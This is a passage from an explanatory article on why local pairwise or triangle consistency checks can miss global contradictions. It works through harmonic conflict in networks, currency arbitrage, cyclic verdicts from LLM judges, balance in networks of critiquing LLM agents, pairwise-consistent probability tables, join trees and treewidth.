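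In a network of five contexts, A, B, C and D form a square, and E has edges to A and B. The triangle A–B–E is *filled* because some people belong to A, B and E, so a reviewer can check the three differences between those contexts together. The square is unfilled because nobody belongs to all four of its contexts.

| Edge | Measured difference | Node part | Triangle part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
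| A to B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| A to E | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E to B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C to D | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| D to A | −2 | −5 | 0 | 3 |

The split takes three steps:

1. Fit node values by least squares, as for clocks. With A at 0, the others are B = 4, C = 6, D = 5 and E = 1. Their differences are the node part.
2. Subtract the node part. This leaves residuals of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, in the order of the table. Going from A to E to B and back to A, they sum to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Spread this equally over the triangle, 1 per edge, with a minus sign on A to B because the loop crosses that edge backwards. (If several filled triangles share edges, least squares finds the amount for each.)
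3. Whatever is left is the harmonic part. It sums to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 around the triangle, but to 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11 around the square.

Suppose an agent knows that the value at A is 0 and wants the value at B. The direct edge gives 5, the route through E gives 8, and the route through D and C gives −5. Removing the triangle part makes the direct edge and the route through E agree on 6. The route through D and C still gives −5, which differs from 6 by 11, the square's error.

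The split works on any graph because its parts are *orthogonal*, meaning that multiplying two of them edge by edge and adding the products gives zero. For example, doing this with any set of node differences and a flow of 1 around a triangle gives the sum of the differences around that triangle, which is zero because every node value cancels. Fitting the node part therefore doesn't change the triangle part, and vice versa.

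The harmonic part is orthogonal to both other parts. Because it is orthogonal to a flow around each filled triangle, it sums to zero around each one and passes every triangle check. A nonzero harmonic part also can't come from node values, because it would then be orthogonal to itself and the sum of its squares would be zero. By the loop theorem, its sum around some loop is therefore nonzero, and that loop is not a filled triangle.

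Orthogonality also makes the squares add up, which gives a measure of each kind of conflict. In the example, the squares of the measured differences sum to 92. The node part accounts for 56, the triangle part for 3 and the harmonic part for 33. Almost all the conflict is thus harmonic. The independent dimensions add up as well:

edges = (nodes − connected components) + triangle dimensions + harmonic dimensions

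In this example, the dimensions are 6 = 4 + 1 + 1. The triangle and harmonic dimensions add up to the cycle rank, so the decomposition divides the possible contradictions into those that triangle checks can find and those they can't.

### Exchange rates

Currency exchange is an example of when triangle checks are enough. Ignoring fees, a trader can profit by exchanging dollars, euros and yen in a loop if the exchange rates around it don't multiply to 1, which is called *arbitrage*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the logarithms of the currencies' values become the node values.

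Jiang and colleagues use exchange rates among seven currencies from November 2007. A dollar bought 0.6869 euros and a euro bought 166.94 yen, so a dollar bought 114.67 yen by way of euros, the same as the direct rate. The direct and indirect rates also match for every other set of three currencies in their table. Because the table has a rate for every pair of currencies, this means that longer loops offer no profit either.

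Mishra constructs a market of 15 currencies with only 30 quoted pairs, which form a graph with 19 triangles. If a trader can use all 19, the market has no harmonic dimensions. But Mishra assumes that some rates between Asian currencies appear at a different time of day from the matching dollar rates, so a trader can execute only 14. The market then has five harmonic dimensions, even though the quoted pairs are the same. Whether a local check can find a contradiction therefore depends on both the graph and which comparisons someone can make together.

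### Can local checks detect the harmonic part?

Mishra's claim rests on a definition. A *consistency check* on a node, an edge or a filled triangle must meet two conditions:

- It uses only the data on the edges and filled triangles immediately around it.
- It reports zero whenever some node values explain those data.

Mishra concludes that no collection of such checks can distinguish a set of data from the same data with a harmonic part added. In the example, the harmonic part around A consists of 2 from A to B, 1 from A to E, 1 from E to B and 3 from D to A. The values A = 0, B = 2, E = 1 and D = −3 explain all four numbers, so a consistency check there gives zero, as it does around every other node. The conflict appears only when someone follows the values all the way around the square.

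The condition about node values excludes checks on the size of an effect. An alarm for any difference above 2 would react to the three harmonic values of 3 in the example, but also to a difference of 5 between two contexts that really do differ by 5. Mishra acknowledges this and limits the claim to checks of consistency. The claim also doesn't cover comparisons with an outside reference, such as the official time for clocks.

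The claim is slightly too strong even for consistency checks, because the definition doesn't restrict what a check reports when the data around it already conflict. Suppose a check divides a triangle's error by the total size of its three differences. It meets both conditions, since it reports zero whenever the triangle closes. In the example it reports 3/13, or 23%. Without the harmonic part, the three differences would be 3, 2 and 4, and it would report 3/9, or 33%. The result therefore depends on the harmonic part, though nobody could tell from the 23% that the square doesn't close. It is still true that **if data pass every consistency check, they still pass after someone adds a harmonic part.** This is enough to show that passing local checks doesn't guarantee a global assignment.

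It is less certain how well the theorem describes real agents. Mishra asserts that the usual checks on context, parameters and intermediate results fit the definition, but doesn't test this on any agent's records. An LLM that reviews a step may well flag an implausibly large effect, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of check.

### What the simulations support

The "agents" in the simulations in Mishra's paper are formulas, and the paper contains no real data or records of LLMs at work. The main experiment has 1,200 runs in each of two invented domains with 16 contexts. One domain sorts kidney patients by disease stage and care setting. The other sorts borrowers by region and phase of the business cycle, and because the phases repeat, its network has loops by design.

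Some of the formulas can abstain when the evidence conflicts. Mishra compares them by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. A smaller area is better. Each cell in the table gives the result for patients and then for borrowers.

| Method | Average error when answering everything | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore context | 0.83 / 0.87 | – |
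| Follow one path | 1.82 / 1.91 | – |
| Follow three paths, abstain if they disagree | 1.18 / 1.28 | 0.813 / 0.884 |
| Least squares, abstain on total conflict | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.402 / 0.367 |
| Least squares, abstain on harmonic conflict | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.373 / 0.329 |

Most of the improvement comes from using all the evidence at once. Following a single path is worse than ignoring context, because errors accumulate along it. Abstaining on harmonic conflict instead of total conflict reduces the area by only 0.029 for patients and 0.039 for borrowers.

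Even these gains are weak evidence, because the simulation added error to the outcomes in proportion to the strength of the harmonic conflict. A method that abstained when harmonic conflict was large was therefore likely to do well. Mishra later calls this design circular, describes that objection as "fatal", and switches to a design in which effect modifiers cause the conflict, as in the trials with older and younger patients. Without effect modifiers, the harmonic part in the new design is zero, apart from rounding error.

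The new design led Mishra to withdraw an earlier claim that triangle conflict is uninformative about the error remaining after least squares. In 1,500 runs, the rank correlation with that error was 0.37 for harmonic conflict and 0.33 for triangle conflict. Harmonic conflict still had a correlation of 0.19 after accounting for the other two parts, so it adds some information of its own. But the gains of 0.029 and 0.039 come from the old design, and ignoring triangle conflict discards useful information only in the new one.

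Mishra now justifies the split between triangle conflict and harmonic conflict by their different remedies. The remedy for triangle conflict is to measure the three differences again. If all three measurements use the same people, they have to agree, as in a three-arm trial. Harmonic conflict has no such shared group, so Mishra recommends dividing the contexts more finely and collecting new data there.

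Mishra also proposes a statistical test for harmonic conflict:

F = (harmonic sum of squares / harmonic dimensions) ÷ (triangle sum of squares / triangle dimensions)

If the data contain only random noise with the same variance on every edge, the numerator and denominator both estimate that variance, so F is usually near 1. A much larger F indicates harmonic conflict. Mishra tried the test on 400 simulated sets of quotes for each of four versions of the 15-currency market.

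| Conflict in the quotes | Median F | Share with significant conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 3.5% |
| Triangle only | 0.02 | 0% |
| Harmonic only | 87.24 | 100% |
| Both | 1.67 | 6% |

When both kinds of conflict are present, the triangle conflict inflates the denominator and hides the harmonic conflict almost completely. In the "triangle only" row, the test never flags a conflict even though the quotes have no global assignment, which contradicts Mishra's description of F as a test of whether a global claim exists. Using the harmonic sum of squares on its own avoids the masking, provided that resampling shows how large it would be from noise alone. Unequal noise also distorts F. When the standard deviations of the edges varied fourfold, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to 7.1%.

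### Missing comparisons hide conflicts

If nobody had run trials of C against B, the HIV network would have had no loop, and analysts would have reported −1.37 for that comparison with no sign that anything was wrong. *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* (Higgins, Jackson and colleagues, 2012) points out that nobody can test an indirect comparison without further information, such as a direct trial.

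Mishra measured this effect by deleting comparisons at random from a network of 25 contexts with 21 harmonic dimensions. An average of 18.3 harmonic dimensions remained with 10% of the comparisons missing, and 8.9 remained with 40% missing. Mishra infers that the number of harmonic dimensions in an incomplete network is a lower bound on the number in the complete one.

This is not true of every network. A square with one diagonal and both triangles filled has a cycle rank of two and no harmonic dimensions. Deleting the diagonal removes both triangles and leaves an unfilled square, so the number of harmonic dimensions rises from zero to one.

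The broader conclusion still holds if one counts all conflicts, not only the harmonic ones. Deleting an edge lowers the cycle rank by one, unless the edge was the only link between two parts of the network, in which case the rank stays the same. Deleting an edge also can't create a contradiction, because node values that satisfied all the edges still satisfy the remaining ones. Missing edges therefore make a network look more consistent overall. They can also hide a conflict from triangle checks. In the square with a diagonal, any contradiction around the outside shows up in at least one triangle, but without the diagonal, only a check of the whole square can find it.

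Some published networks have no loops. *Comparative efficacy of different scoliosis-specific exercise protocols on cobb angle* (2026), a review of exercises for curvature of the spine, analyses five networks. Three of them, covering programme length, session length and session frequency, have no closed loops. The review states that inconsistency testing "was not required" for these three, but also that their consistency could not be assessed statistically, and it advises substantial caution about their rankings.

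## AI judges and reviewers whose verdicts run in a circle

Developers often compare the outputs of language models two at a time, usually with another LLM deciding which is better. This *LLM judge* reads a question and two answers and picks one. Developers use its verdicts to rank chatbots, select training data and, in a workflow, choose which draft goes forward. A ranking has to combine verdicts on many pairs, and sometimes no ranking agrees with all of them. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, every ranking contradicts at least one verdict.

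Here the nodes are answers and the edges are verdicts. Like a deadline, a verdict limits the difference between two numbers. If we number the places in a ranking from the top, "A beats B" means that place(A) − place(B) ≤ −1. When three verdicts form a circle, their limits add up to −3. This is a negative cycle, so no ranking can satisfy all three verdicts.

### Counting cycles from the number of wins

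If the judge has compared every pair, any longer cycle comes with a three-cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a three-cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same step shortens any longer cycle, so checking triples is enough. (In the Hodge decomposition, the harmonic part is zero.)

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that counts the three-cycles without looking at a single triple. With n answers, of which answer i wins s(i) comparisons,

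three-cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(i)(s(i) − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. Only triples without a cycle contain an answer that beats the other two, and each contains exactly one. An answer with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of answers it has beaten. Subtracting these triples for every answer leaves the number of cycles.

Five answers form ten triples. A triple is a cycle unless one answer beats the other two. If each answer wins two comparisons, each beats the other two in one triple, so 10 − 5 = 5 triples are cycles. If the answers win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, one answer beats the other two in 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 triples, so there are no cycles.

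Five is also the maximum number of cyclic triples for five answers. For n answers, the maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by this maximum. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports 639 cyclic triples when a model called JEV compared 80 responses in all possible pairs. That is 0.8% of the 82,160 triples, and the coefficient is 0.97. A judge that decided each comparison by coin toss would make a quarter of the triples cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles.

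Estimating the share of cycles doesn't require a verdict on every pair. If a judge compares a random half of the pairs, about an eighth of the triples will have verdicts on all three pairs, and the share of cycles among those triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples.

A poor choice of pairs can hide every cycle, though. AlpacaEval, a widely used chatbot test, compares each chatbot only with one fixed baseline, so its comparison graph is a star with cycle rank zero. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used each of 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever baseline was used. Comparing every pair and fitting one strength score per chatbot gave a ranking closer to that of human voters.

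### How often LLM judges produce cycles

Published rates of circular verdicts run from zero to 68%, largely because researchers count different things. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts individual answers instead of triples, or sets of three answers. The material being judged also differs. Xu and colleagues gave chatbots everyday instructions and had judges compare the answers of three chatbots at a time, while *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses four summaries of each of 200 newspaper articles.

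| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Instructions with inconsistent verdicts on three chatbots | 21–23% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The same | 4–8% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | Cycles among long answers | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four LLMs | Triples of summaries, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
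| Gupta and Kumar | The same | Documents with at least one cycle | 33–50% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four LLMs | Triples whose verdicts all survive a change of order | 0–1.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers caught in a cycle, including cycles through ties | 68% |

Gupta and Kumar warn that a low rate of cycles per triple hides widespread inconsistency, but some of the contrast arises simply because each document has many triples. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means almost one cycle for every two documents. The uneven spread of cycles across documents is better evidence. On one document, 17 of Mistral-Small's 56 triples (30.4%) were cycles, when the maximum is 20 and coin tosses would average 14.

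Cycles are more common when the answers are close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4% for three clearly different chatbots and 8% for three similar ones. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no majority cycle among four models, one of which was clearly the best.

Stronger judges also tend to produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found this trend in the choices of 20 models. When it excluded models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation remained fairly strong on the Quora data (−0.60) but shrank to −0.25 on the GDPval data, which could easily be due to chance. Even Zarei and colleagues' November 2026 study used judges from 2024 and 2025, so these cycle rates may overstate the problem for the newest models.

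A judge whose verdicts never form a cycle can still be a bad judge. For example, one that always prefers the longer answer is consistent. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of the summaries in their study, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that invents a random ranking for each run and sticks to it, which produces no cycles but gives unrelated rankings from one run to the next. In their tests on ranking homeless households and emergency patients, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

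### Answer order and ties

Some cycles come from the order in which the answers are shown. If a judge always picks the answer it reads first, showing it A then B, B then C, and C then A produces a cycle. An edge check that shows each pair in both orders exposes the problem, because every verdict flips.

The edge check catches many inconsistent verdicts. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the summaries, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article. Only about a third of the triples (2,032) had a stable winner in all three pairs, and just 13 of those were cycles. These are presumably the easier triples, so the low rate of cycles doesn't carry over to the rest.

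The order of the answers doesn't explain every cycle. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where none of its verdicts flipped when the answers were swapped, and only a loop check can detect those.

Xu and colleagues found that letting the judge declare a tie increased both position bias and cycles. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, when judges gave one overall verdict on a pair of summaries, a tie option increased disagreement between the two presentation orders in six of eight settings. When judges compared the summaries on separate criteria and wrote an analysis first, the analysis and the tie option together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. However, most pairs became ties, and only 9% to 29% had a stable winner.

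How researchers count ties can matter more than which judge they test. Suppose a judge ranks five answers from A down to E without contradiction, except that its verdict on A and E flips when the two are shown in the opposite order. Yu and colleagues treat this as a tie and draw an arrow in each direction between A and E. The arrow that puts E above A closes a cycle through all five answers, so 100% of the answers count as inconsistent. Zarei and colleagues would drop the three triples that contain both A and E, and would find no cycles in the other seven. The 68% figure for Qwen2.5-Max is therefore a poor measure of how often that judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

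A judge can also score each answer separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that comparing average scores never produces a cycle. Each answer then has one committed value, so edge checks suffice, although the scores can still be wrong.

### Cycles in matters of fact

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for cycles in models' answers about items that have a true order. For example, they gave models pairs from a set of 20 artworks and asked whether the first came out before or after the second. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 380 questions. For cities and states, the models chose between northeast, northwest, southeast and southwest, and the researchers split each answer into an east–west part and a north–south part.

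They scored the answers as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from the earlier object to the later one for each answer.
2. Rank the objects by how many arrows point at them.
3. Count the arrows that run against this ranking.
4. Divide by the number of pairs, which is 190 for 20 objects.

The result is an upper bound, because finding the smallest possible number of backward arrows is NP-hard. It also combines contradictions within a single pair with those that appear only around longer loops, so we can't tell from the score how many are of the second kind. For example, a model that answers "before" to every question contradicts itself on all 190 pairs and scores 100%, but an edge check would find every one of those contradictions.

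These models are no longer current. GPT-4o scored 4.2% on the artworks and 13.7% on the ancient figures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7% and 9.5%, and Llama-3-8B scored 23.9% and 25.9%.

Lin and colleagues tried two repairs. One flips the backward arrows. The other gives each object a position x on a line and adjusts the positions to reduce a penalty of max(0, 1 + x(i) − x(j)) for every claim that i comes before j. The penalty is zero only if j lies at least one unit beyond i. Both repairs always produce an order, but the order can be wrong. A map of the US states rebuilt from GPT-4o's answers resembled the real map, while the one from Qwen2-7B was close to random.

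A further test measured whether models notice contradictions in what they read. The researchers listed n relations among n fictional places. A chain through the places needs only n − 1 relations, so the extra one closed a loop, and in every list it contradicted the others. The model could either work out the relation between two places or report that the list was inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 98.95%. A model that reported an inconsistency every time would have scored 100%.

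Heng's single agent with the full view did equally well on vocabulary links, but both tests put the whole loop into one prompt.

### Networks of support and critique

Agents in a workflow often review one another's work instead of ranking it. We can mark the edge between two agents with a plus if one supports the other and a minus if one opposes the other. The network is *balanced* if every cycle, ignoring direction, contains an even number of minuses. This is true if and only if the agents can be split into two camps (one may be empty), with support inside each camp and opposition between them. In such a split, every minus edge crosses from one camp to the other, so a path around a cycle must cross an even number of times to return to its starting agent. Four agents in a ring who each oppose their neighbours can be split this way, but three agents who all oppose one another cannot, because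 their cycle has three minuses.

These signs are the "same" and "opposite" labels from the three-agent example, so the spanning-forest check works on them unchanged. Javed (2026), in *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proposes running a version of this check before a group of LLM agents starts work.

Javed also models what happens during the discussion. Each agent has a state x, the logarithm of the odds that it will say "true" rather than "false". In matrix form, the model amounts to

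rate of change of x(i) = Σ w(i,j) · (±x(j) − x(i))

The sum runs over the agents j that agent i hears from, w is the strength of j's influence on i, and the sign is plus for support and minus for critique. So an agent moves towards its supporters' answers and towards the opposite of its critics' answers. In a connected, balanced network with mutual influence, the two camps settle on opposite answers, which is stable but useless for solving a maths problem.

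For unbalanced networks, Javed predicts in the main text that the states grow without limit or oscillate forever, but in an appendix example they shrink to zero. The equation supports the appendix result. If three mutual critics with weights of 1 all start at x = 1, each state initially changes at a rate of −2 − 2 = −4, and all three fall towards zero. Growth is impossible because no agent is ever drawn towards a value larger in magnitude than the largest one present. A state of zero means even odds, so the model predicts that the agents lose all conviction rather than argue forever.

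Javed did test LLM agents, on two sets of school maths problems called GSM8K and SVAMP.

| Arrangement of LLaMA-3-8B agents | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Majority vote | 84.5% | 76.8% |
| Every agent critiques every other | 0% | 0% |
| Overlapping triangles, with repair | 92.4% | 86.3% |

The all-critique network never settled on an answer within 50 rounds, which explains how agents that solve 78% of the problems alone could score zero together. But this doesn't show that odd cycles caused the failure, because the repaired network also had different links, and no network had the same amount of critique in a balanced pattern. Javed also doesn't explain how the main part of the repair, a numerical change to an influence weight, affects agents that exchange text.

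A bigger doubt is whether fixed signs describe how agents behave. Javed's example of a doomed workflow is a ring of a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, in which only the reviewer opposes. The ring has one minus sign, so it is unbalanced. But a fixed minus sign means opposing whatever the other agent holds, while a sensible reviewer objects to a particular flaw and stops once someone corrects it.

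### When a cycle is not an error

Suppose three reviewers rank drafts A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each reviewer is consistent, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses these three orders to show how voting produces cycles, a problem that Condorcet made famous in the eighteenth century. Discarding any one majority verdict would leave a ranking, but the choice would be arbitrary because all three have the same margin. An alert in this case reflects a real disagreement among the reviewers and doesn't mean that any of them made a mistake.

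When verdicts differ in strength, the best repair may not be the one that changes the fewest verdicts. In an example from *Close and Sort* by Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), C beats A with a strength of 25 (in log odds), A beats B with 15, A beats D with 8, D beats C with 6, B beats C with 5, and B beats D with 2. The order A, B, D, C overturns only one verdict, C over A, but that is the strongest one. The order C, A, B, D overturns two weaker verdicts, D over C and B over C, and is the most likely ranking given the strengths.

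Criteria can conflict in the same way as reviewers. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters ranking language models, and found a majority cycle in 51 of 57 school and professional subjects. The test was easy to meet, since a subject counted if any of 20 combinations of three measures produced a cycle among any three models. Still, the trade-off in a model that is accurate but slow is real, and a better judge would not remove it.

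The meaning of a cycle within a single model is less clear. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which found cycles in up to 6.7% of samples, treats them mainly as random errors and deletes verdicts until no cycles remain. Gupta and Kumar also regard the cycles they found as noise, partly because removing the cycles didn't reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the noise explanation by asking seven models the same questions many times. If a model has one fixed ranking plus independent noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise allows, even with the wording and order held fixed. In one moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b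 chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent by itself, and that mixing them produces the cycles, as in the vote of the three reviewers. Their mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of 28 combinations of model and task they found only one ranking, so something else must cause the inconsistencies there. Several models also seemed to need three or more rankings for the half-lives of isotopes, which have only one right order, so multiple rankings may reflect competing guesses as much as competing values.

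Individual verdicts can help narrow down the cause of a cycle if they were recorded separately. If a judge changes its verdict when it sees the same pair again or in the other order, noise or position bias is the more likely cause. A cycle that persists when one judge repeats the comparisons suggests that the judge is mixing criteria, which can be tested by asking about each criterion separately. If every judge is consistent and only the majority verdict is cyclic, asking the judges more questions won't help, and someone has to decide whose priorities count.

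## Probabilities and constraints that fit in pairs but not together

Several agents can give probabilities that match wherever any two agents overlap, while no single joint distribution could have produced them all. This can happen even when the probabilities rule nothing out. Contradictions between verdicts such as "A beats B" are easier to see, because each verdict rules something out.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each have a 50% chance of raising prices this year. Three analysts each study one pair of companies, and each puts an 80% chance on the two doing opposite things. The analyst who studies A and B reports this table:

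| | B raises prices | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A raises prices | 10% | 40% |
| A does not | 40% | 10% |

The other two tables have the same numbers. Each adds up to 100%, and any two analysts agree on the company they have in common, since both give it 50%. Every edge check therefore passes.

A *joint distribution* would assign a probability to each of the eight possible outcomes for the three companies. In each outcome, either all three companies do the same thing and no pair differs, or one company differs from the other two and two pairs differ. The expected number of differing pairs therefore can't exceed 2. The analysts' tables imply an expected number of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4, so no joint distribution fits them.

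We can also try to solve for a joint distribution. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that A, B or C is the odd one out. A and B differ when either of them is the odd one out, so a + b = 0.8, and likewise for the other pairs. The solution is a = b = c = 0.4, which leaves an impossible probability of −0.2 that all three do the same thing. If the analysts had said 60% instead of 80%, the solution would be 0.3 each with 0.1 left over, and a joint distribution would exist. When all three pairs have the same probability of differing, a joint distribution exists only if that probability is at most two thirds.

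As with the deadlines, going around the loop gives a range instead of a single value. If A and C differ, B must match one of them. According to the first two analysts, A matches B 20% of the time and B matches C 20% of the time, so A and C can differ at most 40% of the time. The third analyst says they differ 80% of the time, which is twice that limit. Longer rings allow higher figures. In a ring of five companies, at most four of the five neighbouring pairs can differ at once, so every pair can differ 80% of the time, but no more.

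### When agreement in pairs is enough

Database researchers answered this question for tables that list which combinations of values occur. Two tables agree if they contain the same combinations in the columns they share. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis asked when tables that agree in pairs must all come from one master table. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) restates their answer: **agreement in pairs is enough for every possible set of tables exactly when the overlaps form a join tree.**

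A *join tree* has a node for each table, and the tables that contain any given column must form a connected piece of it. A simple procedure, due to Graham and independently to Yu and Ozsoyoglu, tests whether one exists:

1. Delete any column that appears in only one table.
2. Delete any table whose remaining columns all appear in another table.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. A join tree exists if no columns are left.

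With tables for A–B, B–C and C–D, the procedure deletes A and D first and then everything else. With A–B, B–C and C–A, it can't start, because every column is in two tables and no table contains another. Agreement in pairs then no longer guarantees that all the tables are consistent together, although they can be, as the 60% example shows.

Vorob'ev proved the corresponding theorem for probability distributions in 1962, with a condition that turns out to be equivalent. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) treats the two theorems together. When a join tree exists, the joint distribution is easy to build. For tables on A–B and B–C,

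P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b)

With the analysts' numbers, the probability that A and C raise prices and B doesn't is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.32. Each further table along the tree is multiplied in the same way.

The two theorems have the same condition, but one concerns probabilities and the other concerns which combinations are possible. The analysts' three tables conflict only in their probabilities. Every combination is possible in each table, so a master table that lists all eight outcomes satisfies the database test.

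A cycle in the agent graph does not always rule out a join tree. Suppose three analysts each study one company and all of them also forecast the oil price. Every two analysts share the oil price, so the agent graph is a triangle. But the procedure deletes the three companies and then the duplicate oil columns, so a join tree exists and agreement in pairs is enough. The loop is harmless because the same quantity is shared all the way around. (If the agent graph has no cycle, a join tree always exists.)

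Adding a fourth analyst who forecasts all three companies jointly would also create a join tree, because the new table would contain the columns of the other three tables. The contradiction would then show up in an edge check, since any joint table would disagree with at least one of the 80% tables.

The same failure occurs in physics, with quantum measurements that cannot all be performed together. Each experiment gives a table of probabilities for a few compatible measurements, and the tables agree on the measurements they share, yet no joint distribution fits them all. Physicists call this *contextuality*, and Samson Abramsky and Adam Brandenburger gave a general account of it in 2011. One form depends only on which results are possible, and Heng points out that the three-agent triangle has that form.

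The best-known quantum case is a ring of four measurements in which three neighbouring pairs should match and the fourth should differ. Any fixed set of results meets at most three of the four requirements, or 75%, but quantum systems meet them about 85% of the time on average. The tables are correct, so the error is in assuming that each measurement has a fixed result regardless of which others accompany it.

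### Why no fixed group size is enough

Checking constraints in groups of a fixed size, whether two, three or ten, does not work for every kind of constraint. A liar cycle, which is a ring of equalities with one reversed, becomes consistent when any one requirement is left out. Heng proves this with a parity argument. In a liar cycle of five agents, for example, each pair of neighbours shares an on–off switch. Four of the agents require their two switches to match, and the fifth requires its two to differ.

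If on counts as 1 and off as 0, the sum of an agent's two switches is even when they match and odd when they differ. Four agents require a match and the fifth requires a difference, so the five sums must add up to an odd number. But that total counts every switch twice, which makes it even, so the five requirements cannot all be met.

Such a contradiction is easy to find even in a large ring, because it takes only one pass to add up the requirements or to follow their consequences from agent to agent. Heng therefore distinguishes the size of a contradiction from the difficulty of finding it. On some densely connected networks, step-by-step deductions that consider only a few switches at a time also fail, but solving all the parity equations together still works.

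For some other kinds of constraint, checking every group of a fixed size is enough to show that all the constraints fit together. If each agent is free for one unbroken stretch of time and every two stretches overlap, then all the agents share a free moment. Heng cites the general result, Helly's theorem, which says that checking every group of d + 1 is enough for convex regions in d dimensions.

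### How the shape of a network sets the cost

A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments, far too many to try, but checking them all is usually unnecessary. We can instead cover the variables with overlapping groups that have a join tree, so that every constraint fits inside some group. The *treewidth* w is one less than the size of the largest group, when we choose such a cover to make that group as small as possible. With n variables that each have d possible values, using this cover to check for a global assignment takes roughly n × d^(w+1) steps.

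| Network | Treewidth | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 100 yes-or-no variables | 1 | 400 |
| Ring of 100 yes-or-no variables | 2 | 800 |
| Five variables with 100 values each, all constrained in pairs | 4 | 50 billion |

This is why Heng writes that a hundred agents in a pipeline can take little computation to keep consistent while five closely connected ones take a lot. Heng also cites proofs that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no general method can avoid most of this growth in computation as width increases.

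The same cover works for probabilities. If the claims in a ring are numbered from 1 to 100, the 98 groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and so on up to {1, 99, 100} have a join tree and contain every neighbouring pair. By Vorob'ev's theorem, a joint distribution exists exactly when there is a probability table for each group such that the tables agree with one another and with the original pairs. Finding these tables is a linear program with 98 × 8 = 784 unknowns, which ordinary software solves quickly.

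### Holonomy for relations that cannot be inverted

The loop theorem requires translations that can be undone, but many constraints are looser. If task B must be at least as urgent as task A, for example, one value of A allows several values of B. For such relations, *Categorical Belief Propagation* (ter Horst, Mahadevan and Zambrano, 2026) replaces each translation with a grid of zeros and ones, where a 1 marks a pair of values that can occur together. The holonomy of a loop is then another grid, with a 1 in row x and column y if some chain of allowed steps leads from x around the loop to y.

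Suppose three tasks, A, B and C, each have urgency 1, 2 or 3. B must be at least as urgent as A, C at least as urgent as B, and A strictly more urgent than C. If we start with A = 1 and apply these requirements in order around the loop, we can return to A with a value of 2 or 3. Starting from 2, we can return only with 3, and starting from 3, no allowed value is left. No value can return to itself, so the diagonal of the grid is all zeros and the requirements have no solution. If A only has to be at least as urgent as C, every value can return to itself, and each gives a solution in which all three tasks are equally urgent.

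For a single loop, a solution exists exactly when the diagonal contains a 1. With several loops, a 1 on each diagonal isn't enough, because each loop can be satisfied by a different value, as in the contract example with the accountant and the lawyer.

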